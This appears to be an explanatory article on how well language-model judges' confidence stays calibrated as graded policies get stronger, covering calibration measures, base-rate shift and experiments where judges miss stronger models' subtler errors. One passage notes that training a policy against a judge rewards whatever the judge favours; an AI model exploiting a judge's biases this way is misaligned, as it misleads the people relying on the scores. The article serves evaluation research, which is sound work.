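# Are language model judges still calibrated when the models they grade get stronger?

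## What is a judge's confidence, and when is it calibrated?

A language model judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. It receives a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it returns a verdict. The model that wrote the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (some papers say "generator" or "solver" instead). Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Many judges can also report a confidence in each verdict, which a developer can use to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a person. But policies improve, often while the judge stays the same, and the judge's confidence may then no longer be accurate.

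A judge can grade a benchmark by marking models' answers to a fixed set of questions, and the marks are then used to rank the models. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) notes that judges also supply the reward signal in some forms of alignment training. The training algorithm pushes the policy, which is the model being trained, toward answers the judge prefers. The policy changes with every update, so the judge has to grade a model that keeps changing. A judge can also pick the best of several answers that a model writes to one question. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a test of this kind with four candidate answers per prompt.

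### What a judge returns

The simplest format is a verdict of correct or incorrect, and a judge that works this way is called a verifier. In *SLMJury* (2026), for example, the judge sees the question, a reference answer and the policy's reasoning, and returns "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Undefined". It answers either immediately, within 10 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), or after step-by-step reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens. A reference answer makes the job much easier, but the judge in the *Auditing the Judge* experiments (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) gets only the question and the solution.

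In the pairwise format, the judge compares two answers and names the better one. Radharapu and colleagues use three versions: a plain choice, a separate score for each answer with the higher score winning, and a five-step scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better".

The third common format is a numerical score for a single answer. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts several of these formats to a scale from 0 to 1: accept or reject becomes 1 or 0, a five-point rating $v$ becomes $(v-1)/4$, and a mark $v$ out of 100 becomes $v/100$. Reward models are also judges of this kind. They map a question and an answer directly to a number, and developers usually train them on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that reward models usually give no explanation and that their criteria come from their training data rather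 than from a prompt.

A judge's confidence is the probability it attaches to its verdict. A score of 80 out of 100 for an essay is not a confidence, because it rates the essay without giving the chance that 80 is the right mark. The standard way to turn a reward model's scores into a confidence is the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies much preference training. Under this model, the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(R_a-R_b)})$, where $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the two rewards. A large difference in reward therefore amounts to a confident verdict.

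Checking a judge's calibration also requires a way to decide whether its verdicts are right. In mathematics and code, an answer key or a set of unit tests does this. For chat replies, a verdict usually counts as right if it matches a human label, but people disagree with each other. *The Format is the Filter* uses GPT-4's scores as its reference, so it reports "agreement" rather than "accuracy".

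### Four ways to obtain a confidence

*ConfProBench* (2025) defines confidence as the estimated probability that a model's prediction matches the true label. It lists four families of methods for estimating confidence: token probabilities, stated confidence, consistency across samples, and internal states.

**Token probability.** A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. At the position of the verdict, those probabilities already contain a confidence. Gulati and Wunder ask the judge for a yes or a no. They add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell out "yes" (call the sum $Q_Y$), do the same for "no" ($Q_N$), and take the share that falls to "yes":

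$$p(\text{YES})=\frac{Q_Y}{Q_Y+Q_N}.$$

$p(\text{YES})$ is the judge's probability that the *answer* is correct, while its confidence in its *verdict* is the larger of $p(\text{YES})$ and $1-p(\text{YES})$. A judge with $p(\text{YES})=0.1$ therefore rejects the answer with a confidence of 0.9. For pairwise choices, *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger of the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B".

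Reading confidence from token probabilities requires no extra call to the model and no access to its weights. It does require a provider that returns those probabilities, and many don't. In a test described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. The endpoints were on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google withdrew token probabilities from Gemini starting with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never offered them. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't return them whenever reasoning is on.

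Even where the probabilities are available, they may carry little information. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that a judge that reasons in prose first has already decided by the time it reaches the verdict, so the verdict token only copies that decision. The token's probability is then close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was. Qi and colleagues found this with GPT-4.1-mini on three public fact-checking and summary-checking datasets. With output in a structured format, more than 99% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. But on some of the grading criteria that their employer, the job site Indeed, uses in production, the same model's token probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones very well.

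The most direct way to get a judge's confidence is to ask the judge to state it. Tian and colleagues prompt the judge to return its choice, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation in one reply. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model that produces text, but the score depends on how the prompt is worded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that stated confidence conflates whether the model has any usable information about its own uncertainty with whether it puts that information into words accurately.

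Some methods are hybrids. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which concerns models' confidence in their own answers rather than judges' confidence, describes one in which the model gives its confidence as a digit $d$ from 0 to 9. The method computes $c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\,(d/10+0.05)$, which averages over all ten digits, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of using only the digit the model writes.

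**Agreement over repeated samples** is measured by running the judge several times with some randomness, taking the majority verdict, and using the majority's share of the votes as the confidence. Tian and colleagues use 10 runs, so the confidence in a two-way choice can only be 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.0. The method needs no special access to the model, but every run adds to the cost. Radharapu and colleagues, who tried between 5 and 30 samples and settled on 10, put the typical overhead of such methods at 10 to 20 times the cost of a single verdict. Agreement also measures only how stable a verdict is, so a judge that makes the same mistake in all ten runs gets a confidence of 1.0.

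A variant changes the prompt between runs instead of relying on randomness. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes "simulated annotators", in which the prompt for each run includes a few example preferences from a different human annotator. The method averages the probabilities from the runs, so it needs token probabilities as well as repeated calls.

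**A probe on hidden states.** As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate model that uses this vector to predict whether the judge's verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues fit a linear probe to the hidden state at the judge's last token, using verdicts already known to be right or wrong. Once fitted, the probe adds very little compute to each verdict, roughly a tenth of what the sampling methods use. The method requires labelled verdicts and access to the judge's internals, which rules out closed commercial models. A developer who fine-tunes the judge may have to fit the probe again.

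A probe may also fail to transfer to new data. Gulati and Wunder fitted probes for three open models on one of two mathematics datasets and tested them on the other. Every probe got worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and in five of six cases the judge's plain $p(\text{YES})$ did better than the transferred probe. The datasets differed in difficulty, and the models' numerical precision and the permitted answer length also changed between them. The test did not involve a stronger policy, because each model judged its own answers throughout.

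These four numbers can differ for the same verdict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. So a claim that a judge is calibrated is incomplete unless it is clear which measure of confidence the claim refers to.

### The measures

A judge is calibrated if, for every $p$, a fraction $p$ of the verdicts it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. For example, 80% of its verdicts at 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of verdicts rather than of any single verdict.

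To put numbers on it, take $N$ verdicts. Verdict $i$ has confidence $c_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest measure is the confidence gap, the mean confidence minus the accuracy:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative one is underconfidence.

The most common measure in the literature is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence (0.8 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1.0 and so on), takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its size:

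$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and what happened, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

The last measure, AUROC, is about ordering. Pick one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

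$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every right verdict ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks them no better than chance. Some papers, including Gulati and Wunder's, instead use AUROC to measure whether $p(\text{YES})$ is higher for correct *answers* than for incorrect ones. The two figures are not comparable, because a judge that firmly and rightly rejects an answer gives it a low $p(\text{YES})$ but has high confidence in its verdict.

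### Ten verdicts

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6, and three in each group are right.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The mean confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is 0.15. Each group holds half the verdicts, so the ECE is $0.5\times0.30+0.5\times0.00=0.15$ as well.

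The gap is the average of confidence minus accuracy over the bins, and the ECE is the average of the absolute values of those differences. The two are equal here because no bin is underconfident. If all five verdicts at 0.6 were right, accuracy would rise to 0.80 and the gap would shrink to −0.05, which looks close to perfect. But the ECE would rise to 0.35, because one group would be overconfident by 0.30 and the other underconfident by 0.40, and these errors mostly cancel in the gap.

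The altered example also shows why the choice of bins matters. Putting all ten verdicts into a single wide bin lowers the ECE from 0.35 to 0.05, even though the judge's verdicts and confidence are unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that authors rarely justify their choice of bins.

The original ten verdicts include six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 6 pairs and the lower in 6, and the other 12 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $(6+6)/24=0.5$, so this judge's verdicts at 0.9 are no more likely to be right than those at 0.6. Its Brier score is 0.285. A confidence of 0.6 on all ten verdicts would have given a better score, 0.24, so separating sure from less sure verdicts made the score worse.

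### Calibration is not discrimination

That flat judge deserves a closer look. Take a policy that gets 70% of its answers right, and a judge that accepts every answer with a confidence of 0.7. The share of correct answers is the base rate, and this judge does nothing but repeat it. Its verdicts are right 70% of the time at a stated 70%, so its ECE is 0. Yet it accepts every wrong answer, its AUROC is 0.5, and it is useless for choosing among samples. (It is also calibrated only for as long as the base rate stays at 70%.)

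A judge can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Halving every confidence it reports keeps its verdicts in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but it may ruin the calibration. The same is true of any transformation that preserves the order. In principle, this fault is easier to repair than good calibration with poor discrimination. With labelled examples, one can fit a map from the raw confidence to a corrected probability, but no such map can add information when a judge gives every verdict the same confidence.

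Confidence estimates can be better calibrated without being much better at picking out a judge's wrong verdicts. Radharapu and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired correct and incorrect answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.145. Estimates from a probe fitted on other data had an ECE of 0.077, but the AUROC was 0.58 in both cases.

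Whether a team needs calibration or only a good ordering depends on how it uses the scores. A team that can check only 5% of the answers needs a good ordering, since it will check the 5% with the lowest scores whatever those scores are. Even the AUROC can mislead such a team, because it averages over every possible amount of checking. Gulati and Wunder give a case in which a probe and the judge's $p(\text{YES})$ had similar AUROCs (0.858 and 0.873), but checking 5% of the answers caught 40% of the errors with the probe and 31% with $p(\text{YES})$. A team that accepts every verdict above 0.9 without checking needs calibration, because it relies on the number itself.

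### Two policies, one judge

The question about stronger policies is mostly a question about the gap. Fix the judge, its prompt, the set of questions and the way of obtaining a confidence, and let only the policy change, from a weaker one $W$ to a stronger one $S$. Write $A$ for the judge's accuracy (not the policy's) and $C$ for its mean confidence. The change in the gap is then

$$\text{gap}_S-\text{gap}_W=(A_W-A_S)-(C_W-C_S),$$

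the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence. Suppose that accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If mean confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the judge is as overconfident as before and has at least registered that the work got harder. If it falls only to 0.83, the gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.13. Accuracy could also rise with a stronger policy, in which case the drop is negative and the same formula applies. Equal gaps don't guarantee equal calibration, since errors in different bins can cancel, so the ECE and the Brier score are worth having alongside. But the first thing to establish is this: between a weaker and a stronger policy, does the judge's accuracy drop by more than its mean confidence?

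## What changes for the judge when the policy gets stronger?

When the policy gets stronger, the material a judge grades usually changes in four ways at once. More of the answers are correct. The remaining errors are harder to see. Evaluators often move to harder questions because the old ones no longer distinguish between good models. The answers also change in style and length. Some of these changes can make a judge overconfident and others can make it underconfident, so a change in the confidence gap is hard to interpret without knowing which of them occurred.

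### The four changes

The simplest change is that the base rate, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, rises. This can affect the judge's calibration even if the judge doesn't change. For example, a judge that accepts every answer with a confidence of 0.7 is calibrated when 70% of the policy's answers are correct, but underconfident by 20 points when the policy improves to 90%.

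Stronger policies also make different errors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check solutions for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer of them in the work of more capable policies. A strong policy's wrong solution more often contains an early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by steps that are consistent with it. The judge therefore has less to notice, and its true negative rate (the share of wrong answers that it rejects) falls. The rate probably also falls because the questions that a strong policy still gets wrong tend to be difficult, and a judge that can't solve them either has to find the error without knowing the answer.

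As policies get stronger, evaluators move to harder benchmarks, because one on which every model scores 95% is of little use for ranking them. Developers who train a policy against a judge have a similar reason to drop problems that the policy always solves. Both changes bring the base rate of correct answers back down, perhaps to where it was for the weaker policy, but they don't make the errors crude again. Harder questions may also lead the judge to reject more correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that the true positive rate (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts) falls as problems get harder, while the true negative rate shows no consistent trend with difficulty.

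Style and length can change without any change in correctness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists earlier findings that judges favour longer answers more strongly than people do, favour their own outputs, and are swayed by fake references and rich formatting. A better judge reduces the problem without removing it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured length bias by adding a fixed piece of harmless padding, and the bias fell from 0.547 for the weakest judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, to roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. That experiment varied the judge, not the policy, but the same bias will affect the scores of a new policy that writes longer answers than the old one. Training a policy against the judge also rewards whatever the judge favours.

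### How much an acceptance is worth

The first two changes are easy to put into numbers. Write $p$ for the base rate, $t$ for the judge's true positive rate and $n$ for its true negative rate. Of all the policy's answers, a share $pt$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)(1-n)$ is wrong and accepted anyway. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)(1-n)}.$$

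The judge is right when it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, so its overall accuracy is $pt+(1-p)n$. Its balanced accuracy is $(t+n)/2$, which doesn't contain $p$.

The table below gives three illustrative cases. Zhou and colleagues measured the two true negative rates, 0.68 and 0.17, by having one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, grade mathematics solutions by a weaker policy (Llama-3.1-8B) and a stronger one (Qwen3-32B). The base rates and true positive rates are assumptions.

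| Case | $p$ | $t$ | $n$ | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 76.8% | 79% | 65% |
| Strong policy, same questions | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 81.8% | 57.5% | 83% |
| Strong policy, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 49.4% | 57.5% | 44% |

On the same questions, the judge's accuracy rises by five points when it grades the strong policy, even though it loses most of its ability to spot errors. Of the strong policy's 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and the judge accepts 166 of those. Its accuracy is still high because it accepts nearly everything and most of the answers are correct. Accepting all 1,000 would give an accuracy of 80%, which is less than two points below the judge's.

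On harder questions, the same two rates produce an accuracy of 49.4%, whereas rejecting every answer would have given 60%. Keeping the true positive rate at 0.98 is slightly optimistic, because harder problems tend to lower it. At 0.90, accuracy would be 46.2%.

A developer who looks only at how often the judge accepts answers would see none of this. The weak policy answers 40% of questions correctly, but the judge accepts 55% of its answers. The strong policy answers 80% of the same questions correctly and 40% of the harder ones, but the judge accepts 95% and 89% of its answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw acceptance rate is too high when the policy's accuracy is below a threshold set by the judge's two error rates, and too low when it is above. The threshold is 76% when the judge grades the weak policy and about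 98% when it grades the strong one.

The combination of a very high true positive rate and a very low true negative rate also appears elsewhere. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This finding is about judges' general tendency to agree with what they read, so it doesn't show that stronger policies cause the problem.

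### The base rate on its own

When the strong policy replaces the weak one on the same questions, the base rate of correct answers rises and the errors become subtler. The higher base rate makes an accepted answer more likely to be correct, while the subtler errors make it less likely. To separate the two effects, suppose first that only the base rate changes. The policy gives more correct answers, but its correct answers look just like its earlier correct ones, and its wrong answers just like its earlier wrong ones. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines a prevalence shift this way, and other papers call it a label shift.

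Let $s$ be the judge's probability that an answer is correct, and suppose it is calibrated at base rate $p$. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\Pr(s\mid\text{correct})}{\Pr(s\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The last factor says how much more often the judge gives this score to a correct answer than to a wrong one. In a pure base-rate change it stays the same. If the base rate moves from $p$ to $p'$, only the first factor on the right changes, and taking logarithms shows what the score should now be:

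$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\log\frac{s}{1-s}+\left(\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The log-odds of every score should shift by the same amount, which is the change in the log-odds of the base rate. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for credit risk, where a lender may be able to estimate how many borrowers will default without knowing which ones. Needing this correction doesn't mean the judge is bad, because even a classifier that reports the exact true probabilities for one population needs it for another, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out.

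In the example, the base rate rises from 0.40 to 0.80, which multiplies its odds by 6, from 2/3 to 4. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4. Multiplying those by 6 gives 24, so the score should now be 0.96. A judge that still gives 0.80 is underconfident about that answer.

A rise in the base rate makes a judge underconfident when it accepts an answer but overconfident when it rejects one. For example, a score of 0.20 means that the judge rejects the answer with a confidence of 0.80. If the odds that the answer is correct rise from 1/4 to 3/2, the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, so the rejection has only a 40% chance of being right. The judge mostly accepts a strong policy's answers, so underconfidence will often dominate, but this depends on the mix of verdicts.

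Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, deliberately shifted the base rate. They took 9,999 pairs of chat answers with known preferences and used some of them to fit a map from a judge's score to the chance that answer A is preferred. A won about 51% of the test pairs, and they varied this share in the pairs used for fitting. The estimated win rate on the test pairs was 0.14 too low when A won 30% of the fitting pairs and 0.14 too high when A won 70%. They changed the mix of examples but not the policies, so the experiment separates the effect of the base rate from that of subtler errors.

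Most judges have never been fitted to a labelled set of answers, so it isn't obvious which base rate underlies their confidence. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* describes a model's implicit prior as the base rate consistent with its own probabilities. A judge with an implicit prior of 0.5 could be overconfident about a policy that is right 30% of the time, well calibrated at 50% and underconfident at 80%, even if it assesses each answer in the same way.

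Comparing AUROCs can show whether something besides the base rate has changed. A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect the AUROC of the judge's score for telling correct answers from wrong ones, because AUROC compares one correct answer with one wrong answer, regardless of how many there are of each. Tasche concludes that if the AUROC differs between two populations, they must differ in something other than the base rate. An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that only the base rate changed, since other changes can also leave it the same.

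### Adding subtler errors

Subtler errors change the other factor in the odds. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{1-n}.$$

With the weak policy's rates, the second factor is $0.90/0.32$, or about 2.8. With the strong policy's rates, it is $0.98/0.83$, or about 1.2, so an acceptance is now very weak evidence that an answer is right. If the base rate had risen to 0.80 and the judge had kept its old rates, 92% of the accepted answers would have been right. The strong policy's subtler errors reduce this to 83%, which is still above the weak policy's 65%. If the strong policy got about 61% of its answers right instead of 80%, the two effects would cancel, and an accepted answer would be as likely to be right as before.

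To see what this does to the confidence gap, suppose that the judge was perfectly calibrated on the weak policy. It attached a confidence of 0.65 to every acceptance and 0.91 to every rejection, because those were the shares that were right. Suppose also that it goes on attaching the same two numbers whatever policy it grades. (Whether real judges behave like this is an empirical matter.)

| Situation | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
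|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Only the base rate rises, to 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.86 | −0.15 |
| Strong policy, same questions | 0.67 | 0.82 | −0.15 |
| Strong policy, harder questions | 0.68 | 0.49 | +0.19 |

Mean confidence falls in the last three rows only because the judge accepts more often, and its confidence is lower when it accepts than when it rejects. Its confidence has not fallen for either kind of verdict.

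The same judge, grading the same strong policy, is underconfident by 15 points on the old questions and overconfident by 19 on the harder ones. So knowing that the policy got stronger isn't enough to predict even the sign of the gap. In this illustration, the gap depends mostly on whether the base rate rose with the policy's ability or harder questions held it down. The gap of −0.15 on the old questions also hides overconfidence in the judge's rare rejections, which still carry a confidence of 0.91 but are right only 68% of the time.

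### When the same score stops meaning the same thing

A judge's score can change its meaning when the policy changes, even if the prompts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan call this "transport failure" and reserve "distribution shift" for a change in the prompts. In transport failure, the new policy writes different kinds of answers, and the judge's biases interact with the difference. This changes the relation between the judge's score and the true quality, so a map from one to the other that worked for the old policy no longer works for the new one.

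Suppose a judge gives higher scores to solutions with numbered steps and a final check. The old policy wrote this way mainly when it had solved the problem, so answers that scored 0.8 were right 80% of the time. A new policy writes every solution this way, including the wrong ones. Wrong answers that would have scored 0.5 now score 0.8, so a smaller share of the answers scoring 0.8 are correct, even though the judge, its prompt and the questions haven't changed.

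In symbols, let $S$ be the judge's score, $Y$ the true quality and $f$ the map fitted on the old policy. For the new policy $\pi'$, the map gives the right average only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y-f(S)]=0.$$

Landesberg and Narayan turn this condition into a test that needs a small number of labelled answers from the new policy. In their main experiment, a small GPT-4.1 model was the judge and the much more expensive GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. They fitted the map on answers by Llama 3.3 70B to almost 5,000 chat prompts. The map passed the test for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a policy they instructed to be unhelpful, overestimating that policy's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

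A larger policy therefore doesn't automatically break the map, at least for ordinary chat questions and two models from the same family. But the condition only concerns an average, so a policy can pass even when the map is far too high for some answers and far too low for others, as Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge. The failing policy was also much worse than the original one, so its result shows that transport can fail, but not that greater strength causes the failure.

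The judge's true positive and true negative rates can also change with the policy. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that these rates stay fixed while the base rate of correct answers changes, though they mention that length and style may influence the judge. This assumption is weaker than assuming that a given verdict is always equally likely to be right, because by Bayes' rule that probability changes with the base rate even when the judge's rates don't.

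Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether the rates stay fixed in practice, using multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The paper измеures each judge by Youden's $J$, which is $t+n-1$ and equals 0 for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B. For a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. In mathematics the differences were smaller, and their confidence intervals included zero. The biology results suggest that a judge's error rates depend on which policy it grades, but they don't isolate the effect of the policy's strength, because the two policies come from different families.

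### Which accuracy to compare with confidence

Whether the judge's accuracy falls as the policy gets stronger depends on how accuracy is measured. Computed from the same verdicts on the same questions, overall accuracy rose from 76.8% to 81.8%, while balanced accuracy, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, fell from 79% to 57.5%.

A team that wants to know how far it can rely on the judge's verdicts for a given policy and set of questions needs the judge's overall accuracy, and should compare it with mean confidence over all verdicts. If the team acts only on acceptances, it needs the share of accepted answers that are right, and should compare that with the judge's mean confidence in its acceptances. Both figures are valid only for the base rate at which the team measured them. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn that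 comparing accuracy across samples with different base rates is generally not a meaningful way to evaluate a classifier, because accuracy depends on both the classifier's skill and the make-up of the sample.

Measuring whether the judge has become worse at telling right from wrong requires balanced accuracy or, equivalently, Youden's $J$. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example from safety evaluation in which 8.3% of the responses violated a rule. A judge with 90% accuracy caught 57% of the violations and had a balanced accuracy of 75%, while a judge with 85% accuracy caught 76% and had a balanced accuracy of 81%. The distinction matters less for pairwise judges. Collot and colleagues note that head-to-head comparisons produce balanced labels, so plain accuracy works well for them.

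Balanced accuracy should be compared with a balanced confidence, computed by averaging the judge's confidence separately over correct and wrong answers and then taking the mean of the two. Suppose that a judge's mean confidence on the strong policy's answers is 0.818, equal to its overall accuracy. Subtracting the balanced accuracy of 0.575 would suggest that the judge is overconfident by 24 points, but the whole difference would arise because wrong answers get half the weight in balanced accuracy and only a fifth in mean confidence.

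A developer who worries that a judge will miss a strong policy's mistakes needs to know the judge's accuracy on wrong answers alone, which is the true negative rate. In the illustration, this rate drops from 68% to 17% regardless of the base rate. The developer can check calibration on wrong answers by comparing the rate with the judge's mean confidence in its verdicts on them. A judge that grades 17% of the wrong answers correctly with a mean confidence of 0.8 is overconfident by 63 points on those answers, even if its calibration over all answers looks fine.

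## Does judge accuracy fall as the policy improves?

Judges get worse at rejecting wrong answers as the policy improves, but the size of the drop varies widely. It was 51 percentage points for one judge that graded single answers and about four on average for judges that compared two answers. Judges trained on answers from strong policies mostly showed no drop. The main experiments, from 2025, measured the judges' verdicts but not their confidence.

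### The same questions for every policy

The true negative rates of 0.68 and 0.17 in the illustration above come from an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who used each of 15 models, ranging from Gemma2-2B to GPT-4o, as both a policy and a judge. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Each policy wrote 64 answers to every question. The judge received the question and one answer, without a reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before labelling the answer correct or incorrect.

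Comparing a judge's results on all of these answers would be misleading, because weak policies fail on many easy questions and strong policies fail mostly on hard ones. The researchers therefore computed the true negative rate only on questions that every policy had got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per policy for each question and averaged the results over eight draws. They computed the true positive rate in the same way, using correct answers, so neither the base rate nor the choice of questions can explain a difference in either rate between two policies.

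Qwen2.5-72B was worse at rejecting wrong answers from Qwen3-32B than from Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all the other judges also got worse at this as the policy got stronger, in all three subject areas. True positive rates rose slightly, from mostly above 0.7 to near 1 for the strongest policies, but not enough to make up for the loss. Even if Qwen2.5-72B's true positive rate had risen from 0.7 to 1, its balanced accuracy would have fallen by about 10 points.

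The decline also appeared with two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem before grading, and with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B. It also appeared with two judges that reason at length before answering, though it seems to have been milder for them.

Matching the questions doesn't make the mistakes fully comparable. A strong policy that fails a question once in 64 attempts has made a rare slip, whereas a weak policy's wrong answer may be the one it usually gives. Strength is also relative to the judge. On one group of hard mathematics problems, the policy, Qwen3-32B, solved about 60%, while the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, solved about 40%.

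### How a wrong answer gets past the judge

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick an odd prime or both pick 2, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

On one probability question, Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added the probability of an odd sum to the total and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, identified the contradiction, worked out the correct answer and rejected the solution. On the same question, GPT-4o left out the case in which both people pick 2. The rest of its solution was consistent and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B checked the steps one by one and accepted this solution, although it had found the right answer when it graded the weaker model.

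GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, elementary mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers, and found fewer of these surface-level errors in answers from stronger policies. This fits the explanation that judges rely on visible flaws but doesn't prove it, because the analysis didn't test whether adding a visible flaw to an answer would have helped a judge catch it. GPT-4.1-mini may also have missed more errors in the better-written answers, since it was acting as a kind of judge itself.

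### Harder questions cause a different problem

In the same experiment, judges rejected correct answers much more often on harder questions. Zhou and colleagues divided the questions into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by how often the models solved them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, reports that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

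When a judge rejects a correct answer, it has often solved the problem itself and reached a different, wrong result. For example, GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 to a question about drawing coloured balls because its own solution came to 1/5. An analysis of GPT-4o's verdicts found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems.

Unlike the other judges, the two that reason at length also caught fewer errors on harder questions. A harder benchmark could therefore reduce both rates for such a judge.

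### A larger judge helped little

If stronger policies make subtler errors, the obvious response is to use a better judge. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. For each judge, they discarded the answers it rejected and measured how much the share of correct answers rose among the remaining answers. They grouped the questions by how often each policy solved them, which keeps the base rate of correct answers roughly equal in the comparison.

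GPT-4o's advantage over the small judge shrank as the policies got stronger. On mathematics, both judges were worse at rejecting a strong policy's wrong answers than a weaker policy's, and filtering with either judge raised the strong policy's share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. On the reasoning questions, both judges rejected fewer than half of the strongest policy's wrong answers, and the small judge rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

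The filter therefore helped weaker policies more. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before filtering with GPT-4o and by 2.5 points afterwards.

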